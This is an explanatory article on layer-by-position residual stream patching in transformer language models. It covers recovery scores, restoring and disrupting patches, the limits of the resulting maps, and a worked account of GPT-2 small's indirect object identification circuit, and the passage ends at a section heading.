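# Residual stream patching by layer and token position

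## How a layer-by-position patching experiment is run

Residual stream patching is a technique for finding where a transformer language model holds the information behind an answer, and at which layer that information moves from one token of the prompt to another. The experimenter runs the model on two nearly identical prompts, copies the residual stream vector at one layer and token from one run into the other, lets that run finish, and measures how much the answer changes. Repeating this for every layer and token gives a heatmap of the effect by layer and position. The technique is usually used early in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse engineer neural networks into algorithms that people can understand. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend starting with coarse patches like these before patching single attention heads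 or neurons.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A tokenizer splits the prompt into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The model looks up each token in a table to get a vector called the token's embedding. GPT-2, the OpenAI model family used in much of the early patching work, also adds a vector to the embedding to encode the token's position. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, and these vectors have 768 entries.

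The layers then update the vectors one after another. Each layer has two sublayers, attention and an MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small feed-forward network). Neither overwrites the vector it works on. Each computes something and adds the result, so every token has one running sum that goes from the embedding to the top of the model. That running sum is the residual stream, and its value at one token after a given layer is a hidden state. In the notation of Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, the hidden state of token $i$ after layer $l$ is

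$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}.$$

Attention adds the term $a_i^{(l)}$, the MLP adds the term $m_i^{(l)}$, and $h_i^{(0)}$ is the embedding. "After layer 0" therefore means the embedding, before any layer has done anything.

Attention is the only step that moves information between tokens. An attention sublayer consists of several heads. At token $i$, each head gives a weight to every token up to and including $i$, and adds up what it reads there in proportion to the weights. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write this in a form close to

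$$a_i^{(l)} = \sum_{\text{heads } k}\ \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}^{k}\, h_j^{(l-1)} W^{k},$$

with $\alpha_{ij}^{k}$ the weight that head $k$ gives to token $j$ and $W^{k}$ a matrix of learned parameters. (The formula leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling that most models apply to the vector before each sublayer.) The condition $j \le i$ matters for everything that follows. A token's vector can take in information from earlier tokens but never from later ones, so information in these models travels only forwards through the text.

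The MLP acts on each token separately. It takes $h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)}$ as input and adds its output to the same token's residual stream. It can combine and transform information already in that stream, but it cannot move information in from other tokens.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the final hidden state of the last token by a matrix, which gives a score, the logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Only the last token's stream feeds into the prediction of the next token. If the word that determines the answer appears earlier in the prompt, at least one attention head has to move that information to the last token.

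### The grid of hidden states

The hidden states of one run form a grid, with one row per layer (plus one for the embeddings) and one column per token. Each state depends only on states in the previous row, at its own token and the tokens to its left. When an experimenter replaces a single state, the change can therefore spread to later layers in the same column and, through attention, in columns to the right, but columns to the left don't change.

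An informative patch replaces the residual stream at one or a few token positions in a layer and leaves the other positions unchanged. If every position in a layer is replaced, the later layers receive nothing from the original run, so they reproduce the other run's answer in full, whichever layer is chosen. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) calls all-position patching uninformative for this reason, and patches the residual stream only at the last token before the model's choice.

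A residual patch, the replacement of one whole hidden state, swaps a great deal at once. Unrolling the update equation gives

$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(0)} + \sum_{k=1}^{l}\left(a_i^{(k)} + m_i^{(k)}\right),$$

so the patch exchanges the embedding and every attention and MLP output written at that token up to layer $l$. A component patch replaces only one term of the sum: the output of a single attention sublayer, attention head or MLP.

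### Two prompts, a score and a loop

The experiment starts with two prompts that have the same number of tokens and differ in one detail. The *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a notebook for the interpretability library TransformerLens, uses clean prompts such as "When John and Mary went to the shops, John gave the bag to", which GPT-2 small completes with "Mary". The corrupted prompt changes the second "John" to "Mary", which makes "John" the correct completion. Both prompts are 15 tokens long, including a marker at the start of the text, and they differ only at the eleventh token.

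The map can pick up only information that differs between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching from "The Louvre is in" locates the states that carry information about the landmark. Patching from an Italian version of the same sentence locates the states that carry the language, but it may miss those for the landmark, since both versions name the same one. Both comparisons miss the fact that the sentence calls for a place, because the prompts share it. It also helps if the model answers both prompts correctly before patching. *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3*, a 2026 study of addition, keeps only such pairs so that the model's ordinary mistakes don't affect its patching results.

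The experimenter then measures which answer the model favours, usually with the logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the wrong one. "Right" means right for the clean prompt, so the score is logit("Mary") − logit("John") in both runs. Over eight prompts of this kind, the notebook's average is 3.55 for the clean run and −3.55 for the corrupted run. The averages differ only in sign because each prompt's corrupted version is another prompt in the set, scored with the right and wrong answers swapped.

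The rest is a loop:

```
run the model on the clean prompt; store every hidden state clean[l][i]
s_clean     = score of the clean run
s_corrupted = score of a run on the corrupted prompt

for each layer l = 0 ... L-1:
    for each token i = 1 ... T:
        run the model on the corrupted prompt,
            but replace h[l][i] with clean[l][i] and carry on
        s_patched = score of this run
        map[l][i] = (s_patched - s_corrupted) / (s_clean - s_corrupted)

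draw map as a heatmap
```

Each pass through the inner loop starts from an unpatched corrupted run, so the swaps don't accumulate and each cell shows the effect of replacing exactly one state.

The last line inside the loop computes the recovery:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{patched score} - \text{corrupted score}}{\text{clean score} - \text{corrupted score}}.$$

If a patch raises the logit difference from −3.55 to 2.84, the recovery is (2.84 + 3.55) / (3.55 + 3.55) = 6.39 / 7.10 = 0.90. A recovery of 0 means the patch left the logit difference unchanged, and 1 means it fully restored the clean score. Recovery can also be negative, which means the patch pushed the model further towards the wrong answer, or above 1, which means the patched run favours the right answer more strongly than the clean run did.

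Some cells have values known before the experiment starts, so they can be used to check the code. In the John and Mary example, the two runs are identical at the first ten tokens, so patching there must give 0 at every layer. The prompts differ only at the eleventh token, so in the embedding row that token must give 1 and all others 0. After the last layer, only the final token affects the measured output, so patching it would give 1 and patching any other token would give 0. Between these two rows, the layers over which the effect fades at one token and appears at a later one are the transfer layers.

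### Why the choice of score matters

The logit difference is the logarithm of the ratio between the two answers' probabilities, so a difference of 3.5 means the right answer is about 33 times as likely as the wrong one. Subtracting one logit from the other also cancels anything that raises both names equally, such as a part of the model that promotes names in general. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, recommend the logit difference on these grounds, as does the survey *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024).

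An alternative is to measure the probability of the right answer, as Meng and colleagues did. However, probability depends exponentially on the logits. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started, so a map in probabilities tends to look sharper than the underlying change. Probability also can't fall below zero. In one of Zhang and Nanda's experiments on sentences like the John and Mary prompts, the corrupted run gave the right name an average probability of 0.03. No patch could lower it by more than that, so an attention head that lowers the probability of the right answer was easy to miss.

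Counting correct answers is even coarser. *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3* scores a patch as a success only if the model outputs exactly the sum that belongs to the other prompt. This criterion is clear and strict, but a patch that moves the model halfway to that answer counts as a failure. A cell that looks decisive under such a score may only have pushed a gradual change past the threshold.

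The logit difference can also mislead, because a patch can increase it by raising the right answer's logit or by lowering the wrong one's. In the example above, a patch that left "Mary" and "John" with equal logits would score (0 + 3.55) / 7.10 = 0.5, even if it brought in no information about Mary. Heimersheim and Nanda advise also looking at the individual logits and computing several scores for the same runs. The extra scores take almost no extra compute once the runs exist.

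### Restoring and disrupting patches

The loop copies clean states into the corrupted run. This restoring patch, which much of the literature calls denoising, tests whether a state is sufficient to bring back the right answer while everything else stays corrupted. A disrupting patch, or noising, copies a corrupted state into the clean run to test whether the clean state is necessary for the right answer while everything else stays clean.

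Restoring patches and disrupting patches can give completely different results, as Heimersheim and Nanda show with a toy circuit. Suppose a component C produces the right answer only if components A and B both supply clean information. Restoring either one alone does nothing because the other is still corrupted, but corrupting either one breaks the answer. If C instead needs only one of them, restoring either is enough, and corrupting either one does nothing because the other still supplies clean information. Restoring patches therefore tend to miss components that work only together, and disrupting patches tend to miss components that can substitute for each other.

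When each prompt has its own answer, as with John and Mary, restoring and disrupting patches differ only in which prompt is considered clean. If an experimenter copies a state from the prompt that ends in "Mary" into the prompt that ends in "John", the run is a restoring patch when the "Mary" prompt is considered clean and a disrupting patch when the "John" prompt is. If the recovery is $r$ under one labeling, it is $1 - r$ under the other, so an experimenter who uses every pair in both orders learns nothing new from a separate disrupting map. For such pairs, it is clearer to call the prompts "source" and "target", where the source supplies the state and the target receives it, than to call either one "corrupted". The direction matters more when the corrupted input has no rival answer, for instance after random noise is added to the embeddings.

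### Details that change the map

Copying the state at token 11 of one prompt into token 11 of another makes sense only if the two tokens play the same role. This is easy to arrange with short templates and single-token names, but much harder with natural text, because a tokenizer may split one name into two pieces and leave another whole. Several recent studies discard examples whose tokens don't align. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), which looks at how models cope with damaged inputs, patches only pairs in which the damage preserves the number of tokens (replaced words and misspellings). It leaves out deleted words, inserted distractors, and any other pair of unequal length. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) swaps the names attached to a set of options and can align the name tokens in 86% of cases.

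Such filters keep the comparison clean but narrow it, since short and common names are the most likely to pass. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* instead keeps prompts of unequal length. It matches fixed markers in its template, such as the headings of each part, and aligns the tokens between them by linear interpolation, so the alignment there is approximate.

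Averaging over several prompt pairs matters because the result from a single pair depends partly on its particular words. For example, "John" is a more common token than "Mary", and Nanda reports in *Attribution Patching* that a fixed bias in GPT-2 small raises the "John" logit by about 1 relative to "Mary", roughly a third of the logit difference. Averaging over both orders of each pair cancels this bias. The TransformerLens notebook uses four pairs in both orders, and its clean scores still range from 1.72 to 5.77 across prompts. It averages the scores before computing the recovery, which gives more weight to pairs with a large gap between clean and corrupted scores. The four gaps range only from 6.5 to 8.4, so this choice hardly matters there, but it could with a more mixed set of prompts. An averaged map uses one set of axis labels for all the prompts, so a column headed "John" stands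 for whatever name occupies that position.

"Layer 8" can refer to different points in the model. Some maps label a row by the layer that the patched state is about to enter, others by the layer it has just left. The equation above also numbers layers from 1, while most code numbers them from 0. For a model with 12 layers, the labels compare as follows.

| Hidden state | Layers from 1, state leaving | Layers from 0, state entering | Layers from 0, state leaving |
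|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0 | 0 | no row |
| After the first layer | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| After the eighth layer | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| After the twelfth layer | 12 | no row | 11 |

TransformerLens calls the entering state `resid_pre` and the leaving state `resid_post`. The notebook's map uses `resid_pre` and counts layers from 0, so a patch at its layer 8 excludes what layer 8 adds. *Negative Before Positive* (2026), on how models process positive and negative sentiment, follows the same convention. *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3* and *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026), a study of how a model compares numbers, patch the leaving state. If both maps count from 0, an effect at layer 17 on an entering-state map and one at layer 16 on a leaving-state map can concern the same vector.

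Some studies add a row in the middle of each layer, after attention and before the MLP. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) do this in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, where they intervene after every sublayer. With only one row per layer, a change between neighbouring rows could come from that layer's attention or its MLP.

### What it costs

Each cell needs its own run of the model, so a full map takes layers × positions forward passes for each pair of prompts, plus the clean and corrupted runs. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, so a 15-token prompt needs 180 patched runs, which take little compute. GPT-2 XL has 48 layers, so a 100-token prompt needs 4,800. The total grows in proportion to the number of prompt pairs averaged.

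Cells to the left of the first differing token are zero by construction and can be skipped, which leaves 60 of the 180 cells to run in the John and Mary example. A patched run also matches the corrupted run up to the patched layer, so code that has kept the corrupted states can start from there. Other shortcuts reduce resolution. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* patches every fifth layer plus the second-to-last, so its results don't show in which skipped layer a change took place. It also patches all the damaged tokens together, and *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3* merges the columns into two, the last token and everything before it.

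Nanda's attribution patching replaces the loop with a linear approximation. It multiplies the difference between the clean and corrupted activations by the gradient of the score, which estimates every cell at once from two forward passes and one backward pass. Nanda reports that the approximation is decent for small components, such as the output of one head, but bad for a whole residual stream state, so the slower loop is safer for these maps.

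### Where the method came from

Patching follows the logic of causal mediation analysis, which Judea Pearl put into its modern form in 2001. This method separates the total effect of a cause from its indirect effect, the part that passes through an intermediate variable. Jesse Vig and colleagues applied it to language models in 2020 to study gender bias, and Meng and colleagues used it to study factual recall. In the factual recall experiments, the cause is a corruption of the prompt, the intermediate variable is a single hidden state, and the indirect effect is the patched score minus the corrupted score. Dividing this by the total effect, which is the clean score minus the corrupted score, gives the recovery defined above, but Meng and colleagues used probabilities as scores and did not divide.

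They called their procedure causal tracing. Although the TransformerLens notebook credits them with introducing activation patching, the general name for swapping internal values between runs, variants were in use before 2022. Atticus Geiger and colleagues used one in work from 2020 and 2021, and that line of research calls it interchange intervention. Their aim was somewhat different: they wanted to test whether a network carries out a particular algorithm, by checking that a swapped state changes the output in the way the algorithm predicts. "Causal tracing" still sometimes means only the version with random noise and sometimes any restoring patch, and Heimersheim and Nanda suggest avoiding the term.

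## What one patched hidden state shows and what it leaves open

Each cell of the layer-by-position map is one number, but a residual patch swaps the embedding and every component output at that token so far. Write $\Delta$ for the clean value of a vector minus its corrupted value. Term by term, the difference between the two runs is

$$\Delta h_i^{(l)} = \Delta h_i^{(0)} + \sum_{k=1}^{l}\left(\Delta a_i^{(k)} + \Delta m_i^{(k)}\right).$$

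A restoring patch at layer $l$ and token $i$ adds this vector to the corrupted hidden state. Terms with the same value in both runs cancel, and the patch adds all the others at once. After layer 8 of GPT-2 small there are 17 terms, or 105 if each layer's 12 attention heads are counted separately.

A recovery of 0.9 therefore reflects the combined effect of all the terms in the hidden state. One MLP might account for all of it, ten heads might each contribute a little, or one strong term might outweigh another that favours the wrong answer. The terms also depend on each other, since an MLP takes in whatever earlier layers have written at its token. In *Activation Patching the Residual Stream*, a tutorial that runs the method on Llama-3.3-70B, Rogers calls it a major caveat that the sweep finds where the decisive information is but not which attention layer or MLP created it.

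Only the hidden state that produces the logits can be split into separate contributions to the logit difference. The step from that state to the logits is linear apart from layer normalisation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that the normalisation only reweights the components' contributions, so with its scale held fixed, each component adds its own share to the logit difference. The TransformerLens notebook compares components by these shares, a method called direct logit attribution, which needs no patching. But this method measures only what a component writes directly into the last token's residual stream. Effects that pass through later layers cannot be split this way, because attention and the MLPs are nonlinear.

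### Cells known in advance

When the prompts differ at a single token, the known cells of the John and Mary map have the same values in any model. Every cell to the left of that token is 0. In the embedding row, the cell at that token is 1 and the rest are 0. In the row after the last layer, the cell at the last token is 1 and the rest are 0. These cells give no information about the model, and neither does restoring a whole layer, which always gives 1.

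If the prompts differ only at the last token, the whole map is known in advance. The hidden states at all other positions are identical in the two runs, so restoring the last token's hidden state restores the entire layer, and the last column is 1 at every layer. The tutorial *how to transformer mechanistic interpretability in 50 lines* shows this with the prompt "Her name was Alex Hart. Tomorrow at lunch time Alex", which should continue with "Hart". When the corrupted prompt changes the final "Alex" to "Sarah", only the last column shows an effect, and the effect is the same at every layer.

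*Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026), a study of a transformer that makes predictions from tables, restores the full residual stream one layer at a time and gets about 100% recovery at every layer. The paper calls this consistent with a highly distributed representation, but restoring the full stream guarantees that recovery, even in a model that keeps everything in one place.

In the John and Mary experiment, these rules determine 125 of the 180 cells. The other 55 show at which layers the information moves from the eleventh token to the last, whether it moves all at once, and whether it stops at a token in between. In the two-layer model from the Alex Hart tutorial, it stops at "Hart". When the corrupted prompt changes the first "Alex" to "Sarah", the effect moves to "Hart" in the first layer and from there to the last token in the second. The prompts alone don't determine that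 stop, so it is a finding about the model.

### Two models with the same map

Even a complete route doesn't show what the model computes along the way. Suppose a three-layer toy model completes the three-token prompt "France capital :" with "Paris" and the corrupted prompt "Italy capital :" with "Rome". The model always answers with a capital, so it doesn't need the middle token. Here are two ways it could work.

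In model A, the layer 1 MLP looks up the capital at the first token and adds "Paris" to that token's stream. Attention in layer 2 copies "Paris" to the last token, and layer 3 does nothing.

In model B, layer 1 does nothing. Attention in layer 2 copies the word "France" itself to the last token, and the layer 3 MLP looks up the capital at that position.

Now restore one hidden state at a time in the "Italy" run. If the first token's state after layer 0 or layer 1 is clean, both models answer "Paris", since layer 2 has yet to read that token. After layer 2 the same patch comes too late, because the last token has already received "Rome" in model A and "Italy" in model B. From then on, only restoring the last token's state works. In model A that state already contains "Paris", and in model B it contains "France", which layer 3 turns into "Paris". The two models therefore have the same map:

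| Hidden state | "France" | "capital" | ":" |
|---|---|---|---|
| After layer 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| After layer 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| After layer 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| After layer 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A cell measures whether the rest of the model can produce the right answer from the restored state. A state that encodes "France" works as well as one that encodes "Paris", as long as the lookup happens later in the model. Adding a row between the attention and MLP of each layer wouldn't distinguish the two, because the values in the last token's column are 1 both before and after model B's lookup.

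Component patches do separate the two models. In the "Italy" run, their recoveries are:

| Restored component output | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 MLP at "France" | 1 | 0 |
| Layer 2 attention at ":" | 1 | 1 |
| Layer 3 MLP at ":" | 0 | 1 |

An MLP that adds nothing in either run has no difference to restore, so it scores 0.

Rogers's map leaves open where the model works out a person's profession. The clean prompt asks which of three people has a profession in common with Albert Einstein, and the corrupted prompt asks the same about Taylor Swift. In the early layers the effect is at the token "Einstein", and Rogers suggests that the model may be working out who Einstein is and what he does for a living. That is plausible, but the map would show the same early effect if the model carried only the name to later tokens and worked out the profession there. Nanda similarly notes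 that the John and Mary map, where the effect moves to the last token around layers 7 and 8, shows where the information about the name is but not what the model computes with it.

Another way to separate the models is to choose prompts for which the two kinds of content lead to different answers. Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026) do this in *How VLMs Plan What's Next* with a vision-language model that reads letters off an image. Their source and target images contain different letters, so a patch that carries a letter produces a different output from one that carries only its location.

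### Which component is responsible

Component patches narrow the search, but a component can score high just by copying information, as layer 2 attention does in both toy models, where it scores 1. That is fine for studying how information reaches the last token. *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (Minder, Du et al., 2024), for example, patches only attention outputs at the last token to find out what attention brings in from the context. But a high score can mislead if the question is where the model stores the fact that Paris is the capital of France.

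Heimersheim and Nanda point out that a late component's clean output comes from a run in which all the earlier layers were clean too, so restoring it can bring back the answer even if the earlier components it relied on stay corrupted. In model B, the layer 3 MLP scores 1 by itself, yet it could not have produced "Paris" without the attention sublayer before it. For questions about how components connect, they recommend path patching, which restores a component's output only as input to one chosen later component and leaves it corrupted for all the others.

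Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, go further and argue that activations are the wrong place to look for the source of a capability, because a component can score highly just by collecting or amplifying signals from earlier layers. They copy the weights of single heads and neurons from an instruction-tuned model into its untuned base model, keep the input the same, and measure how much of an internal direction associated with following instructions this recovers. The likely sources were in early layers, while heads in the middle layers mostly gathered and routed their output. The method needs two versions of the same model that differ in the capability, and its results are relative to that pair. A pretrained model that answers questions about capitals may have no such counterpart.

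### Why a column fades

In the toy map, the first token's column drops from 1 to 0 after layer 2, but the information is still at that token. In model A, the first token's hidden state after layer 2 is still the embedding of "France" plus "Paris". Attention copies information without removing it from the token it reads, and components only add to the residual stream, so the information would disappear only if a later component wrote something that cancelled it.

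A hidden state at an earlier token can reach the answer only through attention heads in later layers, either directly or by way of tokens in between. The column fades once the last head that matters has read the token, because after that point restoring the hidden state has no effect, whatever it contains. Gandikota and colleagues say a column in their own map fades because the heads that carry the information onwards have already read the token.

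If several layers read the token, its column fades in steps. For example, if attention copies half of the signal in layer 2 and the other half in layer 3, the first token's column is 1, 1, 0.5, 0 and the last token's is 0, 0, 0.5, 1. An averaged map can also look like this if the whole signal moves in layer 2 on half of the prompts and in layer 3 on the other half. The maps of individual prompts show which case applies.

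In *Represented Is Not Computed*, Darade and Thorat (2026) give direct evidence that a state can keep information after the model has stopped reading it. They trained small ten-layer transformers to extract a digit from a number, given the number, a base and a digit position. For example, 255 in base 16 at position 1 gives 15. They then fitted linear probes, which are simple regressions that predict a quantity from a hidden state. A probe on the digit-position token could recover the number divided by the base raised to that position, an intermediate step of the textbook solution. The fit peaked at $R^2$ = 0.96 and remained good in later layers. But when they blocked the output tokens from attending to that token in the last six layers, accuracy was 99.75%, compared with 99.83% in the intact models. Blocking this attention in every layer except the first cut accuracy to 35%. By layer 5, the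 output tokens had almost all the information they needed from the digit-position token.

The output never used some of the information in that token. Darade and Thorat replaced what the output tokens read there with values from another prompt. If the other prompt had a different number or base, the answers never changed, although the probes had found information about both. If only the digit position differed, 99.84% of the answers switched to the other prompt's. A successful probe shows that information is present, while a residual patch tests the stronger claim that the layers above still use it. The untrained networks also had a good deal of this information, so some of what a probe finds may just be an effect of the architecture on its inputs.

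### When the answer depends on two positions

A cell can also be blank while the model is using the information in it. As with components A and B in the earlier toy circuit, this can happen when the answer draws on two positions, and it depends on the direction of the patch. Take the prompts "cat cat ?" and "dog dog ?", and three toy models that answer yes to the cat prompt and no to the dog prompt:

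- the AND model answers yes only if both words are "cat";
- the OR model answers yes if at least one word is "cat";
- in the additive model, each "cat" contributes half of the score for yes.

In all of them, attention in layer 2 moves the words to the last token. The table gives the effect of patching the words before that happens. For restoring patches, the number is the recovery. For disrupting patches, it is the share of the gap between the clean and corrupted scores that the patch removes. In both cases, 1 means a full effect.

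| Model | Patch | Left word | Right word | Both words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | restoring | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AND | disrupting | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| OR | restoring | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| OR | disrupting | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Additive | restoring | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Additive | disrupting | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

In the AND model, restoring the left word produces "cat dog ?", and the answer is still no. Both words are necessary, but the restoring map is blank at both, even in the embedding row. The rule that one embedding cell must be 1 applies only when the prompts differ at a single token. In the OR model, a disrupting patch produces "dog cat ?", the answer is still yes, and the disrupting map is blank instead.

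Summing a row of a restoring map is a quick check for this. Restoring all positions at once gives 1, so if the row adds up to much less than 1, some positions probably work only in combination. If it adds up to much more than 1, some can probably stand in for others. The sum is only a hint, because positions that push towards the wrong answer also change it. Patching the suspected positions together is a better test. In Gandikota and colleagues' map, there are layers where no single token between the two important ones changes the answer, because the information is spread over several tokens.

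A residual patch replaces the whole hidden state at a token, so it can restore several pieces of information at once. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a toy circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the second layer responds to the two words together. If the corrupted prompt consists of two random words, restoring either embedding alone does nothing. After the first layer, the hidden state at "Peace" contains both words, and restoring it fully recovers the answer. The restoring map therefore starts abruptly at "Peace" after layer 1, although that layer only combined information already present in the two embeddings.

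The same reasoning applies to the backup heads that sometimes take over when another head fails. Nanda links these backups partly to dropout, the practice of randomly disabling connections during training. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which the backup made up for about 0.7 of the lost effect, so a backup can hide most of the damage from disrupting a single head. A residual patch also corrupts any copies that other heads have already written at the patched token, but copies at other tokens remain clean.

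*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) describes how an automated search can go wrong on an AND, where the answer requires both inputs. The search restores one input, finds no change, discards that input as irrelevant and leaves it restored. It then restores the other input, the answer returns, and the search attributes the answer entirely to that second input. The result therefore depends on which input the search restores first. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) proposes running both restoring and disrupting searches and combining the results.

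For layer-by-position maps, this means looking at the two directions separately. Averaging over both orders of each prompt pair is good practice for cancelling a bias towards one answer, but it erases the differences in the table. In the AND model, restoring one "cat" in the dog prompt recovers 0. With the labels swapped, so that "dog dog ?" is the clean prompt, restoring one "dog" in the cat prompt recovers 1. The OR model gives 1 and 0, and the additive model gives 0.5 both times, so all three models average 0.5 at each word.

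## Indirect objects in GPT-2 small: information about a name moves at layers 7 and 8

The John and Mary prompts belong to the indirect object identification task. In "When John and Mary went to the shops, John gave the bag to", John is the subject and Mary is the indirect object, so the natural completion is "Mary", the name that has appeared only once. GPT-2 small reliably predicts the indirect object. On a similar prompt about a bottle of milk, it gives "Mary" a probability of 70% and "John" 4.5%.

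*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced the behaviour to a circuit of 26 attention heads in seven classes. On its account, the model finds the two names, detects which one the sentence repeats, and predicts the other. The paper used path patching and other fine-grained methods, so the task is a good test of how much of a mechanism a layer-by-position map reveals.

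### Reading the map

The TransformerLens notebook averages its map over eight prompts of 15 tokens. Each row stands for the state entering a layer, counted from 0.

The 55 cells that the prompts don't fix in advance lie in the columns for the second name, "gave", "the", "bag" and the final "to". In outline, the map looks like this:

| State entering | First ten tokens | Second name | "gave the bag" | Final "to" |
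|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 (embedding) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Layers 1 to 7 | 0 | near 1 | near 0 | near 0 |
| Layer 8 | 0 | falling | near 0 | rising |
| Layers 9 to 11 | 0 | near 0 | near 0 | near 1 |

Until layer 7, restoring the second name's state recovers almost the whole clean score, and restoring any other state does almost nothing. From layer 9 on, only restoring the last token's state recovers the score. Information about the name therefore moves to the last token at layers 7 and 8.

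The three columns in between, for "gave", "the" and "bag", stay blank throughout. All three tokens can attend to the second name, so the information could have stopped at one of them on its way, as it does at "Hart" in the two-layer model described earlier. Nanda considers this direct route and the sharpness of the transition the interesting part of the result.

Row 8 is harder to interpret. By layer 8, the heads in layer 7 have already read the second name in the corrupted run and written the result to the last token. Restoring the second name at this point gives the heads in layer 8 clean information, but the last token still has the corrupted signal from layer 7. The two signals favour different names, so the score falls between its clean and corrupted values.

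A score near 0.5 is also weak evidence on its own, because a patch can reach it just by removing the model's preference for the wrong name, which moves the average logit difference from −3.55 to 0. A score near 1 is stronger evidence, because the model has to prefer the right name about as strongly as it did in the clean run.

### What the moving information could be

The two prompts differ in one word, so the map shows where the model holds information derived from that word, and Nanda warns against reading more into it. According to Wang and colleagues, the model detects at the second name that "John" has occurred before, and heads in layers 7 and 8 then move this result to the last token. But a different model could do the detection later. Its heads in layers 7 and 8 would be "subject movers" that copy only the name "John" to the last token, and later heads would copy every name in the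 prompt that doesn't match it. The effect would still appear at the second name until layer 7 and at the last token from layer 9, just as the two toy models that look up a capital at different tokens have the same map.

The choice of prompts adds a further ambiguity. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), which studies patching in the same circuit, distinguishes ABB sentences, where the indirect object comes first, from BAB sentences, where it comes second. Each pair in the notebook contains one of each. Changing the repeated name from "John" to "Mary" also changes the position where the repeated name first appears, from the third token to the fifth. The signal at the last token could therefore mean "avoid John" or "avoid the name at token 3". According to Nanda, the circuit tracks both, and either signal is highly effective on its own.

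The notebook does give evidence against another possibility, that the last token already contains the answer "Mary" when layer 9 begins. It applies the logit lens, which converts the last token's state after each layer directly into logits, skipping the remaining layers. Before layer 7 this shows no preference for the right name, and nearly all of the preference appears with the attention sublayer of layer 9. So the state entering layer 9 is enough to restore the answer, even though the logit lens can barely read the answer from it. The logit lens can miss information that a state holds in some other form, but the result suggests that the last token has received information about how to find the name and not yet the name itself.

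### Patching attention, MLPs and single heads

The notebook then repeats the sweep with component patches. For attention outputs, the early layers matter at the second name and the later layers at the last token, which matches the residual map. Layers 7, 8 and 9 have a clear positive effect, but layers 10 and 11 do not.

Patching MLP outputs has little effect, except at the second name, where patching the first MLP's output has a large effect. Nanda thinks this has nothing to do with indirect objects. GPT-2 small uses the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors and to turn the final vector into logits, and he guesses that the first MLP makes up for this by acting as an extension of the embedding. Later layers would then get information about the current token from the first MLP's output, so patching it would matter at the second name, the only place where the two prompts contain different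 tokens. He says his evidence for this is only suggestive.

To patch single heads, the notebook replaces one head's output at all positions at once. Researchers write a head as its layer and its number within the layer, so 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9, both counted from 0. Ten heads stand out, in three groups:

| Heads | Where their output matters | Where they attend |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0, 5.5, 6.9 | Second name | 3.0 to the earlier copy of the name, 5.5 and 6.9 to the word after it |
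| 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Last token | Second name |
| 9.9, 10.7, 11.10 | Last token | Indirect object |

Heads 5.5 and 6.9 are induction heads, which find an earlier copy of the current token and attend to the token after it, normally to predict that the same token will come next. Nanda finds it odd that the model uses them here, because the word after the first "John" is irrelevant to the task. He guesses that the model already had these heads and reused them because they respond only when a token repeats.

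The second group moves information between tokens. Wang and colleagues call these S-inhibition heads (S for subject) because their output stops later heads from attending to the repeated name. The third group contains the name movers, such as 9.9, which copy the name they attend to into the prediction. It also contains two negative name movers, 10.7 and 11.10, which attend to the right name and lower its score.

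Each head sets its attention weights by comparing a query vector from the token that is reading with a key vector from each earlier token, then uses those weights to mix the earlier tokens' value vectors. The notebook patches the attention weights and the values separately. Patching only the values affects the middle group and leaves the early and late groups almost unchanged, while patching only the attention weights does the reverse.

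The choice of prompts accounts for much of this split. The two runs are identical up to the tenth token, so a head that attends only to the names in the first clause gets the same values in both runs, and only its attention pattern can differ. The middle heads attend to the second name in both runs, but the values there differ. The informative result is where each group attends, and the patches are consistent with it.

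In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) used path patching and found the same arrangement in the larger GPT-2 Medium. They also studied a task in which the prompt lists coloured objects and asks for the colour of one of them. About 78% of the most important heads (25 out of 32) are the same in both tasks. In the colour task too, early heads detect that the object in question is mentioned for the second time, and heads in the middle layers move this information to the last token. There it directs the mover heads towards the colour of the repeated object, whereas in the sentences with two names it directs them away from the repeated name. When Merullo and colleagues blocked attention from the last token to the relevant words of the question, accuracy fell from 49.6% to 35%, about the same as picking one of the three colours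 at random.

A layer-by-position map would probably show information moving from the repeated word to the last token in both tasks, because it doesn't distinguish a signal to attend to a position from a signal to attend elsewhere.

### Why the later heads don't appear on the residual map

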